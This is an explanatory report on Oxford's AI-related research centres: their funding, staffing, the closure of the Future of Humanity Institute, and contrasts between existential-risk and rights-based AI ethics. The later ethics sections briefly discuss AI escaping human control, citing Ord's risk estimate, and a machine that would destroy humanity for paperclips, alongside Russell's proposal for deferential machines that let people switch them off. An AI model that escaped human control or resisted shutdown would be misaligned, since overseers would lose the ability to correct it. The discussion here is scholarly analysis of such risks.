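# Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and the University's Other AI Centres

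## Five Oxford centres that have studied AI

The Institute for Ethics in AI ("the Institute") is a research institute in the University of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Its staff work on moral and legal questions about artificial intelligence (AI), from privacy to the use of algorithms in criminal justice. A 2019 gift to the University from Stephen Schwarzman, co-founder and chairman of the investment firm Blackstone, made the Institute possible. Four other Oxford bodies have worked on overlapping questions. Three of them also have "Institute" in their names, so outsiders easily mix them up.

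The oldest is the Oxford Internet Institute (OII), the University's social science department for the study of the internet and digital technology. According to the OII's *Our History*, it opened in 2001 with money from Dame Stephanie Shirley, founder of the software company Xansa, and match funding from the Higher Education Funding Council for England. The Uehiro Oxford Institute ("Uehiro") was called the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics until October 2024. Practical ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with particular decisions, as in medicine, technology and public policy. Uehiro's job advert *Director* (2026) describes the centre's question more broadly as "How should we live?"

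The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and it closed on 16 April 2024. It studied existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses its long-term potential. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (AIGI), a programme of the Oxford Martin School, is the youngest of the five. AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. The University's events calendar, OxTalks, lists a talk under AIGI's name on 25 March 2024, so the programme was running at least three weeks before FHI closed.

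| Centre | Founded | Host | Main funder | Central question | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Institute | 2019 (announced); first director in post October 2020 | Faculty of Philosophy | Stephen Schwarzman | Which ethical problems does AI raise, and how should people answer them? | Open; Edward Harcourt, Director, first appointed as interim |
| FHI | 2005 | Faculty of Philosophy | Open Philanthropy, a US grant-maker, in its later years | What threatens humanity's survival and long-term future? | Closed since 16 April 2024; Nick Bostrom was its director |
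| Uehiro | Early 2000s as a centre; October 2024 as an institute | Humanities Division (earlier the Faculty of Philosophy) | Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education | How should we live? | Open; Thomas Douglas, Interim Director |
| OII | 2001 | A department of its own, in the Social Sciences Division | Stephanie Shirley (founding gift) | How do the internet and digital technology change society? | Open; Scott Hale, Director |
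| AIGI | By March 2024 | Oxford Martin School | Not identified | How can governments and institutions govern advanced AI? | Open; Robert Trager and Michael Osborne, Co-Directors |

Two of these leaders are new. Hale took over the OII in January 2026, and its directors usually serve three-year terms (Oxford Internet Institute, 2025). Douglas has led Uehiro since 1 October 2026. He is interim director while the Humanities Division looks for a permanent one, according to the University of Oxford's *New Interim Director for Uehiro Oxford Institute*.

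### Faculties, divisions and the Martin School

The "Host" column matters because it shows where each centre sits within Oxford. The University groups its academic work into four divisions: Humanities, Social Sciences, Medical Sciences, and Mathematical, Physical and Life Sciences. Each division contains faculties or departments, where most academics have their university posts. The colleges are self-governing and separate from the divisions, but many academics hold a college fellowship as well as a university job.

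A research centre's level within the University determines who hires for it. The Institute sits at the lowest of these levels, inside a faculty. The December 2019 advert for its first director, PhilJobs' *Ethics in AI Institute Director*, made the director answerable to the chair of the Philosophy Faculty Board. It also asked for a record of winning research income and a willingness to help with the Institute's fundraising.

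Junior posts follow the same pattern. The University of Oxford's *Early Career Research Fellow in Philosophy/Ethics in AI (AI and Theoretical Philosophy)* advertises a three-year job from October 2025. The Faculty of Philosophy was the employing department, the Institute's director was the line manager, and Balliol College supplied a fellowship with its own teaching duties and housing allowance. The duties included applying for outside grants and representing the Institute at fundraising events. An institute that shares its posts in this way can't easily grow if its faculty is unwilling, even if donors are keen.

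Uehiro used to be in the same position but is now one level higher, as an institute of the Humanities Division. The OII has been a full department from the start. AIGI is part of the Martin School, which runs programmes that draw on several disciplines. One of AIGI's two directors, Trager, is a social scientist who specialises in international relations, and the other, Osborne, specialises in machine learning, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *About* page.

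The Institute for Ethics in AI shares some staff with other parts of the University. Its *Institute team* page lists Ekaterina Hertog as an associate professor jointly with the OII, and Ignacio Cofone as a professor of both the Institute and the Faculty of Law.

### The Schwarzman gift

Schwarzman's donation was originally meant for a building. Forbes' *Why Blackstone Cofounder Steve Schwarzman Donated $188 Million To Support The Humanities* gives his side of the story, based largely on an interview with him. In December 2017 Louise Richardson, then Oxford's vice-chancellor, brought him a plan to bring the scattered humanities departments together. He thought it too modest and asked for a bigger one. Meanwhile he was hearing about AI from technology founders, including Jack Ma of Alibaba, who warned him about mass unemployment. During the talks with Oxford, Schwarzman proposed that the University's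 humanities scholars study the ethics of AI. Oxford hesitated at first, then took up the idea.

The result was a gift of £150 million in June 2019. The University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes the gift as funding the creation of the Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities, with the Institute as one of the building's occupants. Times Higher Education's *Oxford receives £150 million gift to study humanities and AI* (2019) likewise describes a humanities centre that would house an AI ethics institute. Hellard's *Oxford University accepts £150m for AI ethics research* contradicts the University's announcement by treating the whole amount as money for an AI ethics institute.

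The announcement of Schwarzman's £150 million gift gives no separate figure for the Institute, and later statements only raise the total. At the groundbreaking in February 2023 he added £10 million, which brought his giving to £185 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Groundbreaking ceremony marks start of Schwarzman Centre construction*; another £25 million must have arrived in between. The Institute's share can't be worked out by subtraction, because the Observer newspaper reported that the full cost of the building was undisclosed, as the encyclopedia entry *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities* notes. Most of the money very probably went into the building, which was the largest building project Oxford had ever undertaken, with a 500-seat concert hall and space for seven faculties. It would therefore be a mistake to use either total as the Institute's budget when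 comparing it with FHI's or AIGI's.

The Schwarzman Centre opened to academics on 13 October 2025. It houses two of the five centres, the Institute and the OII, along with the Faculty of Philosophy, according to the University of Oxford's *Stephen A. Schwarzman Centre for the Humanities opens in Oxford* (2025). Uehiro was still in Littlegate House, elsewhere in the city, when it advertised for researchers in December 2025 (AcademicJobs' *Career Development Research Fellows X 2*, 2025). AIGI belongs to the Martin School, whose address is 34 Broad Street. FHI had closed before the building was ready. The centres' locations therefore don't follow the University's administrative divisions, since the Institute shares a building with the OII, a social science department, but not with Uehiro, the other philosophical centre in its own division.

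### When the Institute began

Accounts date the Institute's beginning to three different years. One is 2019, when the University announced the Institute and the gift together in June. Daily Nous' *New "Human-Centered AI Lab" at Oxford* gives 2020, when the Institute's first members joined. John Tasioulas, a moral and legal philosopher from King's College London, became its first director that October. The University of Oxford's *Inaugural academic team appointed to Oxford University's Institute for Ethics in AI* lists a founding team of seven: Tasioulas, two associate professors, two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students. One of the associate professors, Carissa Véliz, came from Uehiro, and one of the postdocs, Carina Prunkl, came from FHI.

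The third date comes from the Institute for Ethics in AI itself. *About the Institute* says it "launched in 2021" but doesn't say what happened that year. Tasioulas had been in post for months by then, so work can't have started in 2021. The date most likely refers to a formal public opening.

### Mission and directors

Tasioulas wanted philosophy at the Institute's centre. In *John Tasioulas on Ethics in AI*, an interview with Pickles (2020), he called the Institute "strongly embedded in philosophy" and said he knew of no other centre like it. He complained that much talk about AI ethics recycled the language of corporate governance. His model was bioethics at its best, where people with deep training in moral and political philosophy had shaped a practical field, though he also called bioethics a cautionary tale. The Institute still describes its aim as doing for AI what philosophers did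 for medical ethics some forty years ago.

The Institute's mission statement commits it to interdisciplinary research on AI ethics, "including issues of safety and governance", along with accessible writing for the public and links to government, business and charities. On paper, this remit covers both safety, which FHI worked on, and governance, which AIGI works on. The research themes on the same page are narrower. They cover governance and human rights, family life, medicine and social care, and basic philosophical questions about AI, such as how closely machine intelligence resembles human intelligence. The problems given as examples are face recognition, voter profiling, brain-machine interfaces, weaponised drones and the future of employment. Neither list includes human extinction, and the page does not explain "safety" further. A shorter mission statement, on the Institute's home page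 in August 2026, omits the word "safety" and refers to "independent and informed perspectives on AI ethics".

Tasioulas resigned as director in September 2025. Edward Harcourt, an Oxford philosopher who works on the boundary between ethics and the philosophy of mind, succeeded him. Harcourt had earlier been a research director at the Arts and Humanities Research Council, a public funder. The Institute for Ethics in AI's notice, *Professor Edward Harcourt MBE appointed Director of the Institute*, describes the post as interim, with a term of twelve months.

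Oxford has most likely kept Edward Harcourt on as director, but his permanent status is unconfirmed. The organisers of a Munich conference in January 2026 described him as interim (DLD's *Edward Harcourt*). By August 2026 the Institute's team page listed him simply as "Director", as does the University of Oxford's *Professor Edward Harcourt*, a profile from the same year, though a change of title on a web page doesn't confirm a permanent appointment. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Vacancies* listed two communications jobs that August and no directorship. If his term began when Tasioulas left, it would have run out in the autumn of 2026.

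### The fellowship programme and the lab

Two newer ventures have widened the Institute beyond its core of philosophers. The larger is the Accelerator Fellowship Programme, a five-year scheme that brings in outside experts to work on regulation, industry practice and public awareness. Caroline Green, the Institute's Director of Research, leads it, and the Stephen A. Schwarzman Foundation funds it, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI launches Accelerator Fellowship Programme*. It is unclear whether this money counts towards the £185 million. The Faculty of Philosophy also handled the hiring for this scheme. Its advert for a head of the scheme, PhilJobs' *Director of Research*, used a longer title ending in "Ethics, AI and Governance".

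The first four fellows were Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; the legal scholar Cass Sunstein; Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and studies bias in AI systems; and Yuval Shany, a former chair of the UN Human Rights Committee. Shany's project concerns digital human rights, and in October 2026 the Institute's *Towards a global AI human rights law* presented his analysis of a new UN Human Rights Council resolution on AI. By that month the Accelerator Fellowship Programme also listed Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, and Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook and heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Russell's presence is some evidence that the commitment to "safety" in the mission statement is serious, though a visiting fellowship is a much smaller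 commitment than a permanent research group.

The other venture is the Human-Centered AI Lab, where philosophers and technologists try to turn philosophical ideas into open-source software. Philipp Koralus directs the lab, and its funding comes from the Cosmos Institute, founded by the AI entrepreneur Brendan McCord. The Institute for Ethics in AI therefore has at least one donor besides Schwarzman, its main donor.

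### How the University tells the centres apart

In November 2025 Oxford appointed Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist and the Principal of Jesus College, to the new post of Chair of AI@Oxford Research. The University's announcement, *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research*, includes a rare official attempt to distinguish the Institute from AIGI. It describes AIGI as "dedicated to understanding how AI can be governed safely, ethically, and effectively", and the Institute as bringing philosophers together with experts from the humanities, policy and industry to confront the ethical questions raised by implementing AI.

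This doesn't clearly distinguish the two centres, since the description of AIGI includes the word "ethically" and governance is one of the Institute's themes. The announcement's next sentence says "this initiative" combines philosophy, law, public policy and computer science to inform debates on governance, but it isn't certain which centre that means. The two differ more clearly in their staff, who are mostly philosophers and lawyers at the Institute and a mixture of policy researchers and machine learning specialists at AIGI. The announcement mentions neither Uehiro nor the OII, although both work on AI.

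Shadbolt's job is to map and coordinate AI research across the four divisions, present it to partners and policymakers, prepare large funding bids and oversee a shared website. The divisions pay for the initiative jointly, with support from the John Fell Fund, the University's internal research fund. He told the student newspaper Cherwell that he hoped to attract "new partnerships, and investments" (*Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford*, 2025). The faculties, the divisions and the Martin School still decide what the centres study and whom they hire. Shadbolt also sits on the senior management team of the Institute for Ethics in AI as its Distinguished Senior Scientist, and the Institute calls him its "founding architect".

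## Three institutes and the Faculty of Philosophy

From October 2020 to April 2024, the Faculty of Philosophy housed FHI, Uehiro and the Institute. FHI has since closed and Uehiro has moved to the Humanities Division, leaving only the Institute in the Faculty. Nearly everything on the public record about FHI's closure comes from people who worked there. The Faculty has said almost nothing publicly about it.

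### How FHI began beside Uehiro

FHI owed its start partly to Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who still works part-time at Uehiro. The journalist Ough reports in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* that Bostrom learned through Savulescu that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, planned to fund research at Oxford on the future. Bostrom put his case to the University's development office. In 2005 Martin gave the University more than £70 million, a small part of which funded FHI, initially for three years.

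The Uehiro Centre was then about two years old. Anders Sandberg, who joined FHI in January 2006, dates the Centre's founding to 2003 in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) and recalls that FHI "incubated inside and alongside the Centre". He calls this final report on FHI an epitaph and admits that it is neither unbiased nor complete. The two centres shared offices in Littlegate House, which also housed other small research groups.

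They also shared FHI's first major project, ENHANCE, which ran from 2006 to 2008 with European Union money and examined the ethics and social effects of enhancing human abilities. Researchers from FHI and Uehiro formed its Oxford branch and studied cognitive enhancement, meaning ways to improve memory, attention and other mental powers. Savulescu and Bostrom then edited the book *Human Enhancement* (2009) together. Sandberg says openly that FHI used the grant partly as cover, producing what the funder wanted while making room for the questions its staff cared about more.

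By 2010 FHI was winding down most of its enhancement work and turning to AI and global catastrophes, whereas bioethics and neuroethics are still among Uehiro's main subjects. The two centres, both part of the Faculty of Philosophy, stayed neighbours until 2021, when FHI moved to Trajan House on the edge of the city. It shared that building with the Centre for Effective Altruism and similar charities outside the University, which try to work out how to do the most good with the money and time available.

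### FHI's money and staff

FHI was poor for its first decade. In the early years it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they took on work they thought less important because it came with funding. Sandberg gives these sums for its main grants:

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, founding grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, programme on future technology | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
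| Amlin, a reinsurance company | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Future of Life Institute, a US charity | 2015 | $1.8 million |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

The 2018 grant was about three times the total that the Martin School, Amlin and private donors had given FHI up to 2016. Sandberg says the donation behind it was the largest in the Faculty's history at the time. But FHI never spent a large part of the grant, which he attributes to the Faculty's limited capacity to handle hiring and to the freeze that followed.

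FHI still grew quickly, reaching about 40 staff just before the pandemic, along with interns, summer fellows and visitors. Much of the growth came from the Research Scholars Programme, which gave promising young researchers two years at FHI, and from an AI governance team that Allan Dafoe set up in 2017. The governance team became FHI's largest, then left the University in 2021 to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the Faculty's restrictions.

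### From the freeze to the closure

In 2020 the Faculty stopped FHI from hiring and raising funds. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late 2020 and writes that FHI could sometimes negotiate exceptions. The restrictions also affected a project that had an offer of philanthropic funding. Jan Kulveit, who had led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it worldwide. The University found the grant too hard to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. By June 2022 FHI's headcount had fallen back to its 2017 level.

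On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published, with an apology, a 1996 email to a mailing list in which he had asserted that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. He did so because he had learned that a critic was about to release the email. The apology also drew criticism, including from some FHI staff. While it investigated, the University suspended Bostrom and barred him from contacting colleagues or doing any FHI work. In August 2023 a University representative told him that the University did not consider him a racist and accepted that his apology was sincere, and he went back to work.

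FHI's senior staff meanwhile looked for a solution. They considered joining one of the colleges, transferring to the Faculty of Physics, leaving Oxford altogether, or hiring a chief executive so that Bostrom would direct only the research. They were reluctant to leave because they didn't want to give up the Oxford connection. Ough reports that some of them suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of sabotaging the transfer to Physics.

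The Faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), according to the institute's closing statement. One researcher, Lewis Hammond, learned in March 2024 that the institute would soon close, when an IT worker came to his desk and told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Why FHI closed

Sandberg's main explanation is "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails. It had taken that many emails to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the University had approved it.

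Bostrom agrees, and attributes the bureaucratic problems to a clash of cultures. He told Ough that the Faculty thought in terms of replacing one teacher of ancient philosophy with another every forty years, while FHI wanted to hire fast and change direction. By 2019 or 2020, he said, the rules had multiplied so much that he wished he had closed FHI himself. The University told him the closure was due to its lack of operational capacity to manage FHI. When he asked whether the email was a factor, the University said it was not. Oxford hasn't contradicted his account.

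FHI's own people have also criticised it, and their criticism deserves extra weight because it runs against their interests. Sandberg concedes that "we did not invest enough in university politics and sociality" to keep a stable relationship with the Faculty. He also admits that FHI made serious missteps in communicating with other parts of the University and partly failed to reorganise as it grew. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the Research Scholars Programme, had made a similar case in a letter to Bostrom when he resigned in August 2021. In the letter, which he later showed to Ough, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's standing in the University. The letter reached the Faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom thought it well-meant but said it "set us back administratively by about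 a year".

The University's irritations with FHI, as Ough lists them, were small. FHI staff used Gmail instead of Outlook and travelled without risk assessments, and the Faculty once had to keep paying for a SIM card that FHI had bought for a guest and forgotten to cancel. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former FHI administrator, wrote that FHI "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Niel Bowerman, its assistant director from 2015 to 2017, pointed to a deeper difference: the Faculty valued peer-reviewed papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued ideas that might improve the world. Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, another young Oxford centre that studied big questions but in a more conventional academic style, had survived the same bureaucracy. That institute has since closed too, which weakens the comparison.

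Outsiders have offered other reasons for FHI's closure. The philosopher Émile Torres called its outlook a "noxious ideology" and "eugenics on steroids", according to Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*. Nothing shows that the Faculty shared this view or acted on it. In *FHI has shut down yesterday*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because some of FHI's later work, such as a proposal for a national biosecurity institute, looked to them like activism. Another replied that academics publish policy proposals all the time, many of them more controversial. In the LessWrong forum's thread *FHI Future of Humanity Institute has shut down 2005 2024*, one participant had heard that hiring many junior people was largely to blame, but another objected that this was only a small part of the reason.

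The email affair probably made a rescue harder without being the reason FHI needed one. The freeze began more than two years before the email came out. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who had been consulted before the scandal for a review of FHI's position within Oxford, described relations as "already highly dysfunctional". But the affair left FHI without its director for about seven months, just when it most needed someone to negotiate for it.

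The University has never published a fuller explanation. Its spokesperson told Cherwell that closing FHI was a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers for their important contribution. When Ough sent detailed questions, the University replied with a short statement that it regularly reviews the best structures for its research. The two complaints together are the likeliest explanation: the administration was slow and disliked exceptions, and the director had neglected the people who could grant them. It is impossible to judge how much each mattered without the Faculty's own records.

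### Did the Institute replace FHI?

Oxford announced the Institute in June 2019, the Faculty froze FHI's hiring in 2020, and the Institute's first director joined the same faculty that October. An observer could easily conclude from these dates that Oxford had replaced a troublesome centre with a respectable one.

But no public document links the two decisions. When the University of Oxford announced the Institute's first team in 2020, it mentioned FHI only as the place Carina Prunkl was coming from. It credited the original proposal for the Institute to Nigel Shadbolt, who does not appear in any account of the quarrel over FHI. Neither Sandberg's account of FHI's last years nor Ough's history mentions the Institute, though both writers had good reason to report any grievance FHI's staff held about it. In 2024 the University said that researchers elsewhere in Oxford would probably continue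 FHI's line of work, but it named no successor. A LessWrong commenter who looked through Oxford's other centres saw some overlap in scope between the Institute and FHI, but thought the Institute's research was different and much less influential, and didn't suggest that it had displaced FHI.

The Institute's early events also count against the idea of a plan to push FHI out. Its seminar series began in November 2019 with the stated aim of introducing Oxford's researchers to one another's work (TORCH's *Ethics in AI Seminar*). The first session had speakers from Uehiro and the OII. At the second, in January 2020, Dafoe and Prunkl of FHI spoke on AI governance and ethics (Oxford Podcasts' *Carina Prunkl*). In November of 2020, the year the freeze began, the series still listed an FHI speaker, with others from Uehiro and the OII, for an event on AI and autonomy (Oxford Talks' *Carina Prunkl*).

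Money wasn't a motive either, as far as anyone can tell. FHI had millions of pounds it couldn't spend, and the Institute had its own donor, Schwarzman.

The Institute may have competed with FHI for administrators' time without anyone intending it as a replacement. Both centres depended on the Faculty to process their appointments, and Sandberg and Bostrom each report that the Faculty or the University said it lacked the administrative capacity. In 2020 the Faculty was taking on the new institute just as it stopped FHI from recruiting. That the two competed is a guess from the timing, and only the Faculty's internal papers could confirm it.

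### How Uehiro left the Faculty

In October 2024, Uehiro left the Faculty but stayed in the University, which FHI had failed to do. Its job advert *Director* credits the change to support from the Uehiro Foundation on Ethics and Education. The moral philosopher Roger Crisp led the centre through the change and was director for about three years, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *New Interim Director for UOI*. Preparations for the move therefore probably overlapped with FHI's final months.

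FHI also had a generous donor, so that can't be the whole explanation. Uehiro also does a lot of work that a university recognises, such as teaching. Its part-time master's degree in practical ethics drew 108 applications for 28 places, according to the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Annual report 2025-26* (2026), and its staff teach and mark for the Faculty's own courses. FHI's researchers had no duty to teach. The Institute is more like Uehiro, since the two associate professors on its founding team also became tutorial fellows of colleges, a post that normally involves teaching undergraduates.

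Uehiro has grown as a result of its promotion. It now pays for research projects of two to four years from its own funds, and five new postdoctoral researchers joined in 2025–26. It has more room in Littlegate House because most of the art historians on its floor moved to the Schwarzman Centre, and it is looking for ways to move closer to that site.

### Uehiro's work on AI

Uehiro was studying AI before the Institute had any staff. Thomas Douglas, whose appointment as interim director starts in October 2026, presented Uehiro's research at the first Ethics in AI seminar in 2019. Much of Uehiro's current work concerns medicine. Hazem Zohny has led a project on how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, might talk to patients in different styles, so that people could choose how they receive medical information. The public can try these styles. Douglas is working with a team in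 Copenhagen on an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of major depression from Danish registry data, and on whether family doctors should use it.

The largest new AI project at Uehiro deals with insurance. From September 2025 to August 2028, Jonathan Pugh is studying how AI, digital health tools and genetic tests let insurers price life, critical illness and income protection cover for each person. Half of the project covers privacy and consent, and the other half covers fairness. Fairness is difficult because insurance traditionally pools risk, and the better a company can predict who will fall ill, the less the healthy need to subsidise the sick. Students have taken up related questions, such as whether language models could help doctors judge if a young person is competent to decide on treatment.

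Zohny and Crisp also hosted a workshop with Akita International University in Japan in November 2025 on whether language models can reliably carry out reflective equilibrium, the philosophical method of adjusting general principles and particular moral judgements until they fit together. AI ethics and data ethics are the most popular modules on the master's course.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's work is closest to that of the Institute for Ethics in AI in health and care. Caroline Green, the Ethics Institute's Director of Research, studies AI and human rights in health and social care, according to the Ethics Institute. She starts from the rights of the people receiving care, while most of Uehiro's projects are about what would make a decision in a clinic or an insurer's office fair or properly informed. A chatbot that talks to a frail patient raises both sets of questions, so the two centres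 could easily work together. However, Uehiro's annual report doesn't list the Ethics Institute as a partner in any of its new projects.

### Researchers who moved between the centres

People have moved between the centres more readily than projects have. Carissa Véliz was a research fellow at Uehiro when she spoke at the first seminar in 2019, on the place of philosophy in AI ethics. She moved to the Institute the next year and remains there. The University of Oxford presented her book *Privacy Is Power* as one of the Institute's first works, but it was due out in September 2020, before the Institute's director had started, so she very probably wrote most of it at Uehiro. Her latest book, *Prophecy*, is about prediction and power, which is close to Uehiro's research on predictive technologies (Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr Carissa Véliz*).

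Prunkl's path from FHI was less direct. She left the Institute for an assistant professorship in the ethics of technology at Utrecht, according to Utrecht University's *Dr. Carina Prunkl*. In *About me*, on her website, she describes herself as a researcher at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, and a senior research fellow at the Institute. She also says she is lead writer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a survey of the risks of advanced AI. Her work on the report and on human oversight of general-purpose AI is the clearest case of someone from FHI bringing safety research to the Institute. The Institute's team page doesn't list her among its staff but names her as a colleague on a project about children's agency in the age of AI.

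More recently, Thomas Mitchell moved from Uehiro to the Institute, where he is a postdoctoral fellow working on trustworthy AI. As a Uehiro researcher, he helped teach a ten-week course on the ethics of technology in a women's prison. The course finished in March 2025. The doctoral students Bryce Goodman and Helena Ward are on both centres' lists.

Uehiro's remaining ties to FHI are mainly through Douglas, who published a paper with Bostrom and Sandberg in 2016 on the "unilateralist's curse". The curse is that when any one of several well-meaning people can take a risky step alone, the one who most overestimates its benefits is likely to take it, even if all the others rightly hold back. The paper recommended that people in this position lean towards conforming with the group.

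## Individual rights and human survival as starting points

FHI and the Institute both did moral philosophy in the same faculty, but their best-known arguments have different starting points. Bostrom and his FHI colleague Toby Ord started from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. John Tasioulas and Yuval Shany, at the Institute, take a rights-based approach. They start from what each person can demand of others, and they resist trading that away for a larger total benefit. In practice the two arguments often support the same policies, and they differ most sharply over people who don't exist yet.

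### The case for putting survival first

Bostrom's argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) begins with the number of people who could live in the future. He supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and that at least a billion people can live on it at a time. If each person lives for a hundred years, the future could hold 10⁹ × 10⁹ ÷ 10² = 10¹⁶ lives.

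If someone could lower the risk of losing that future by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸), the expected gain would be 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives. A change in risk too small for anyone to notice would be worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom regards this as the cautious version because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. With those included, he estimates 10⁵⁴ years of experience. He argues that even if that estimate has only a one per cent chance of being right, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would do many times more good than saving a billion lives. From this he draws a rule he calls "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. He offers it as a rule of thumb and accepts that there are other moral ends.

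In *The Precipice* (2020), which he wrote as a research fellow at FHI, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years at one in six. He thinks AI that escapes human control is the largest single source of that risk, at one in ten. These figures are his considered judgements rather than the results of a formula. He also gives reasons for caring about the risk that don't rely on counting future lives. A catastrophe would kill people alive now and betray earlier generations who built things for their descendants to inherit.

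If Bostrom's sum counts only the roughly eight billion people now alive, a risk reduction of 10⁻⁸ saves 80 lives in expectation, so nearly all of his hundred million are future people. But cutting the risk of extinction by a whole percentage point would save 80 million living people in expectation. So if Ord is even roughly right about the danger, a person who gives no weight to future generations still has a strong reason to act.

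### Tasioulas's humanistic ethics

In his *Daedalus* essay *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, Tasioulas (2022) criticizes a tendency he finds among computer scientists and economists to treat ethics as the task of predicting which act will satisfy the most human preferences. His main example is Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). He does not discuss Bostrom or Ord in the essay.

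Tasioulas makes two objections that he believes are fatal. First, adding up preferences can override rights, which "erect strong barriers to what can be done to individuals". If enough Romans enjoyed the spectacle, their pleasure would outweigh the wish of a few Christians not to be fed to lions. Second, preferences are a poor guide in themselves, so ethics has to ask what people should prefer. Preferences may rest on prejudice or false information, or people may have learned to want little because they live under oppression.

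Russell's proposal is more careful than this suggests. His *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* gives three principles for building AI: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. The safety comes from the uncertainty, because a machine that may be wrong about what people want has a reason to ask them and to let them switch it off. In his essay for the same issue of *Daedalus*, Russell describes such machines as more controllable and deferential. An engineer could keep this design and replace "preferences" with something richer.

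This defence doesn't answer Tasioulas's objection about rights, however. A machine that serves more than one person has to weigh them against each other, and Russell's first principle sets no limit on what it may do to one person for the sake of the others.

Tasioulas also suspects that preference utilitarianism is close to a default position among leading figures in AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives him some support. Alignment means getting AI systems to act as people intend. The paper argues that most approaches to it assume at least two of four theses about preferences, one of which is that a system serving many people should maximise the satisfaction of their combined preferences. These approaches include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's judgements of their answers. But engineers can use that method without believing any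 moral theory, so the paper is better evidence of how they design systems than of their ethical views.

In place of maximising, Tasioulas proposes an ethics with three features:

- **Pluralism.** There are many values, and some can't be measured on a common scale. Teaching may suit a person better than surgery without there being one best profession. Human rights are not the master value either, because AI also damages the environment, and because nobody has a right to mercy or solidarity, which still matter.
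- **Procedures.** How a decision comes about can matter as well as the result. A cancer patient mainly wants the correct diagnosis, whoever or whatever makes it. A defendant sentenced by a "robot judge" loses something even if the sentence is less biased, because the judge is no longer a fellow citizen who can answer for the decision.
- **Participation.** A good life consists partly of doing things. A basic income would therefore not fully compensate people who lose their work to machines, and citizens should help decide how AI develops instead of leaving it to a few companies.

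So Tasioulas is a pluralist who gives rights great weight but does not derive everything from them. In *Interview with John Tasioulas* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, he connected the Institute's deeper questions to human dignity, which people have traditionally located in their capacity for rational autonomy. In *AI Ethics with Aristotle* (2024), Ober and Tasioulas argued that Aristotle's ethics already offers the best framework for AI, and that it is a mistake to think the technology forces us to start from a blank slate.

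His reasons for setting extinction aside are weaker. In the *Daedalus* essay, he doubted that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people in all areas, would appear in the foreseeable future, and he thought it a distraction from nearer problems. He wrote this before the release of ChatGPT, and it is much less convincing now. He also objected to calling a machine "superintelligent" if it would wipe out humanity to make paper clips, since intelligence should include choosing sensible ends. That is a fair point about the word, but such a machine would be dangerous whether or not it counted as superintelligent.

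### Shany and Resolution 63/15

Shany works on turning concerns like these into law. His project on the Accelerator Fellowship Programme includes implementing an AI bill of rights. An international bill would set out in one place the protections that people in every country have against AI systems. He has written about two candidates for inclusion on the Institute for Ethics in AI's *AI Ethics at Oxford Blog*, a right to a human decision maker (2023) and a right to human-to-human interaction (2024). The first is close to a legal version of Tasioulas's point about the robot judge.

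On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15 on AI and human rights without a vote. Thirteen states co-sponsored it. Velez (2026) reports in *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* that Bangladesh and other countries of the Global South led the effort because they wanted to keep technical capacity from concentrating in a few hands. The Council had passed four earlier resolutions on new technologies, but Shany, in an analysis for the Institute for Ethics in AI, calls this the first detailed one devoted to AI alone.

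The resolution asks states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules, and to take appropriate measures against the harm AI does to those rights. It also asks them to allow for differences in national capacity, help other states take part in regulation and ensure access to information about AI systems. The preamble calls for meaningful human oversight, effective remedies and due diligence, in which governments and companies look for likely harms and deal with them.

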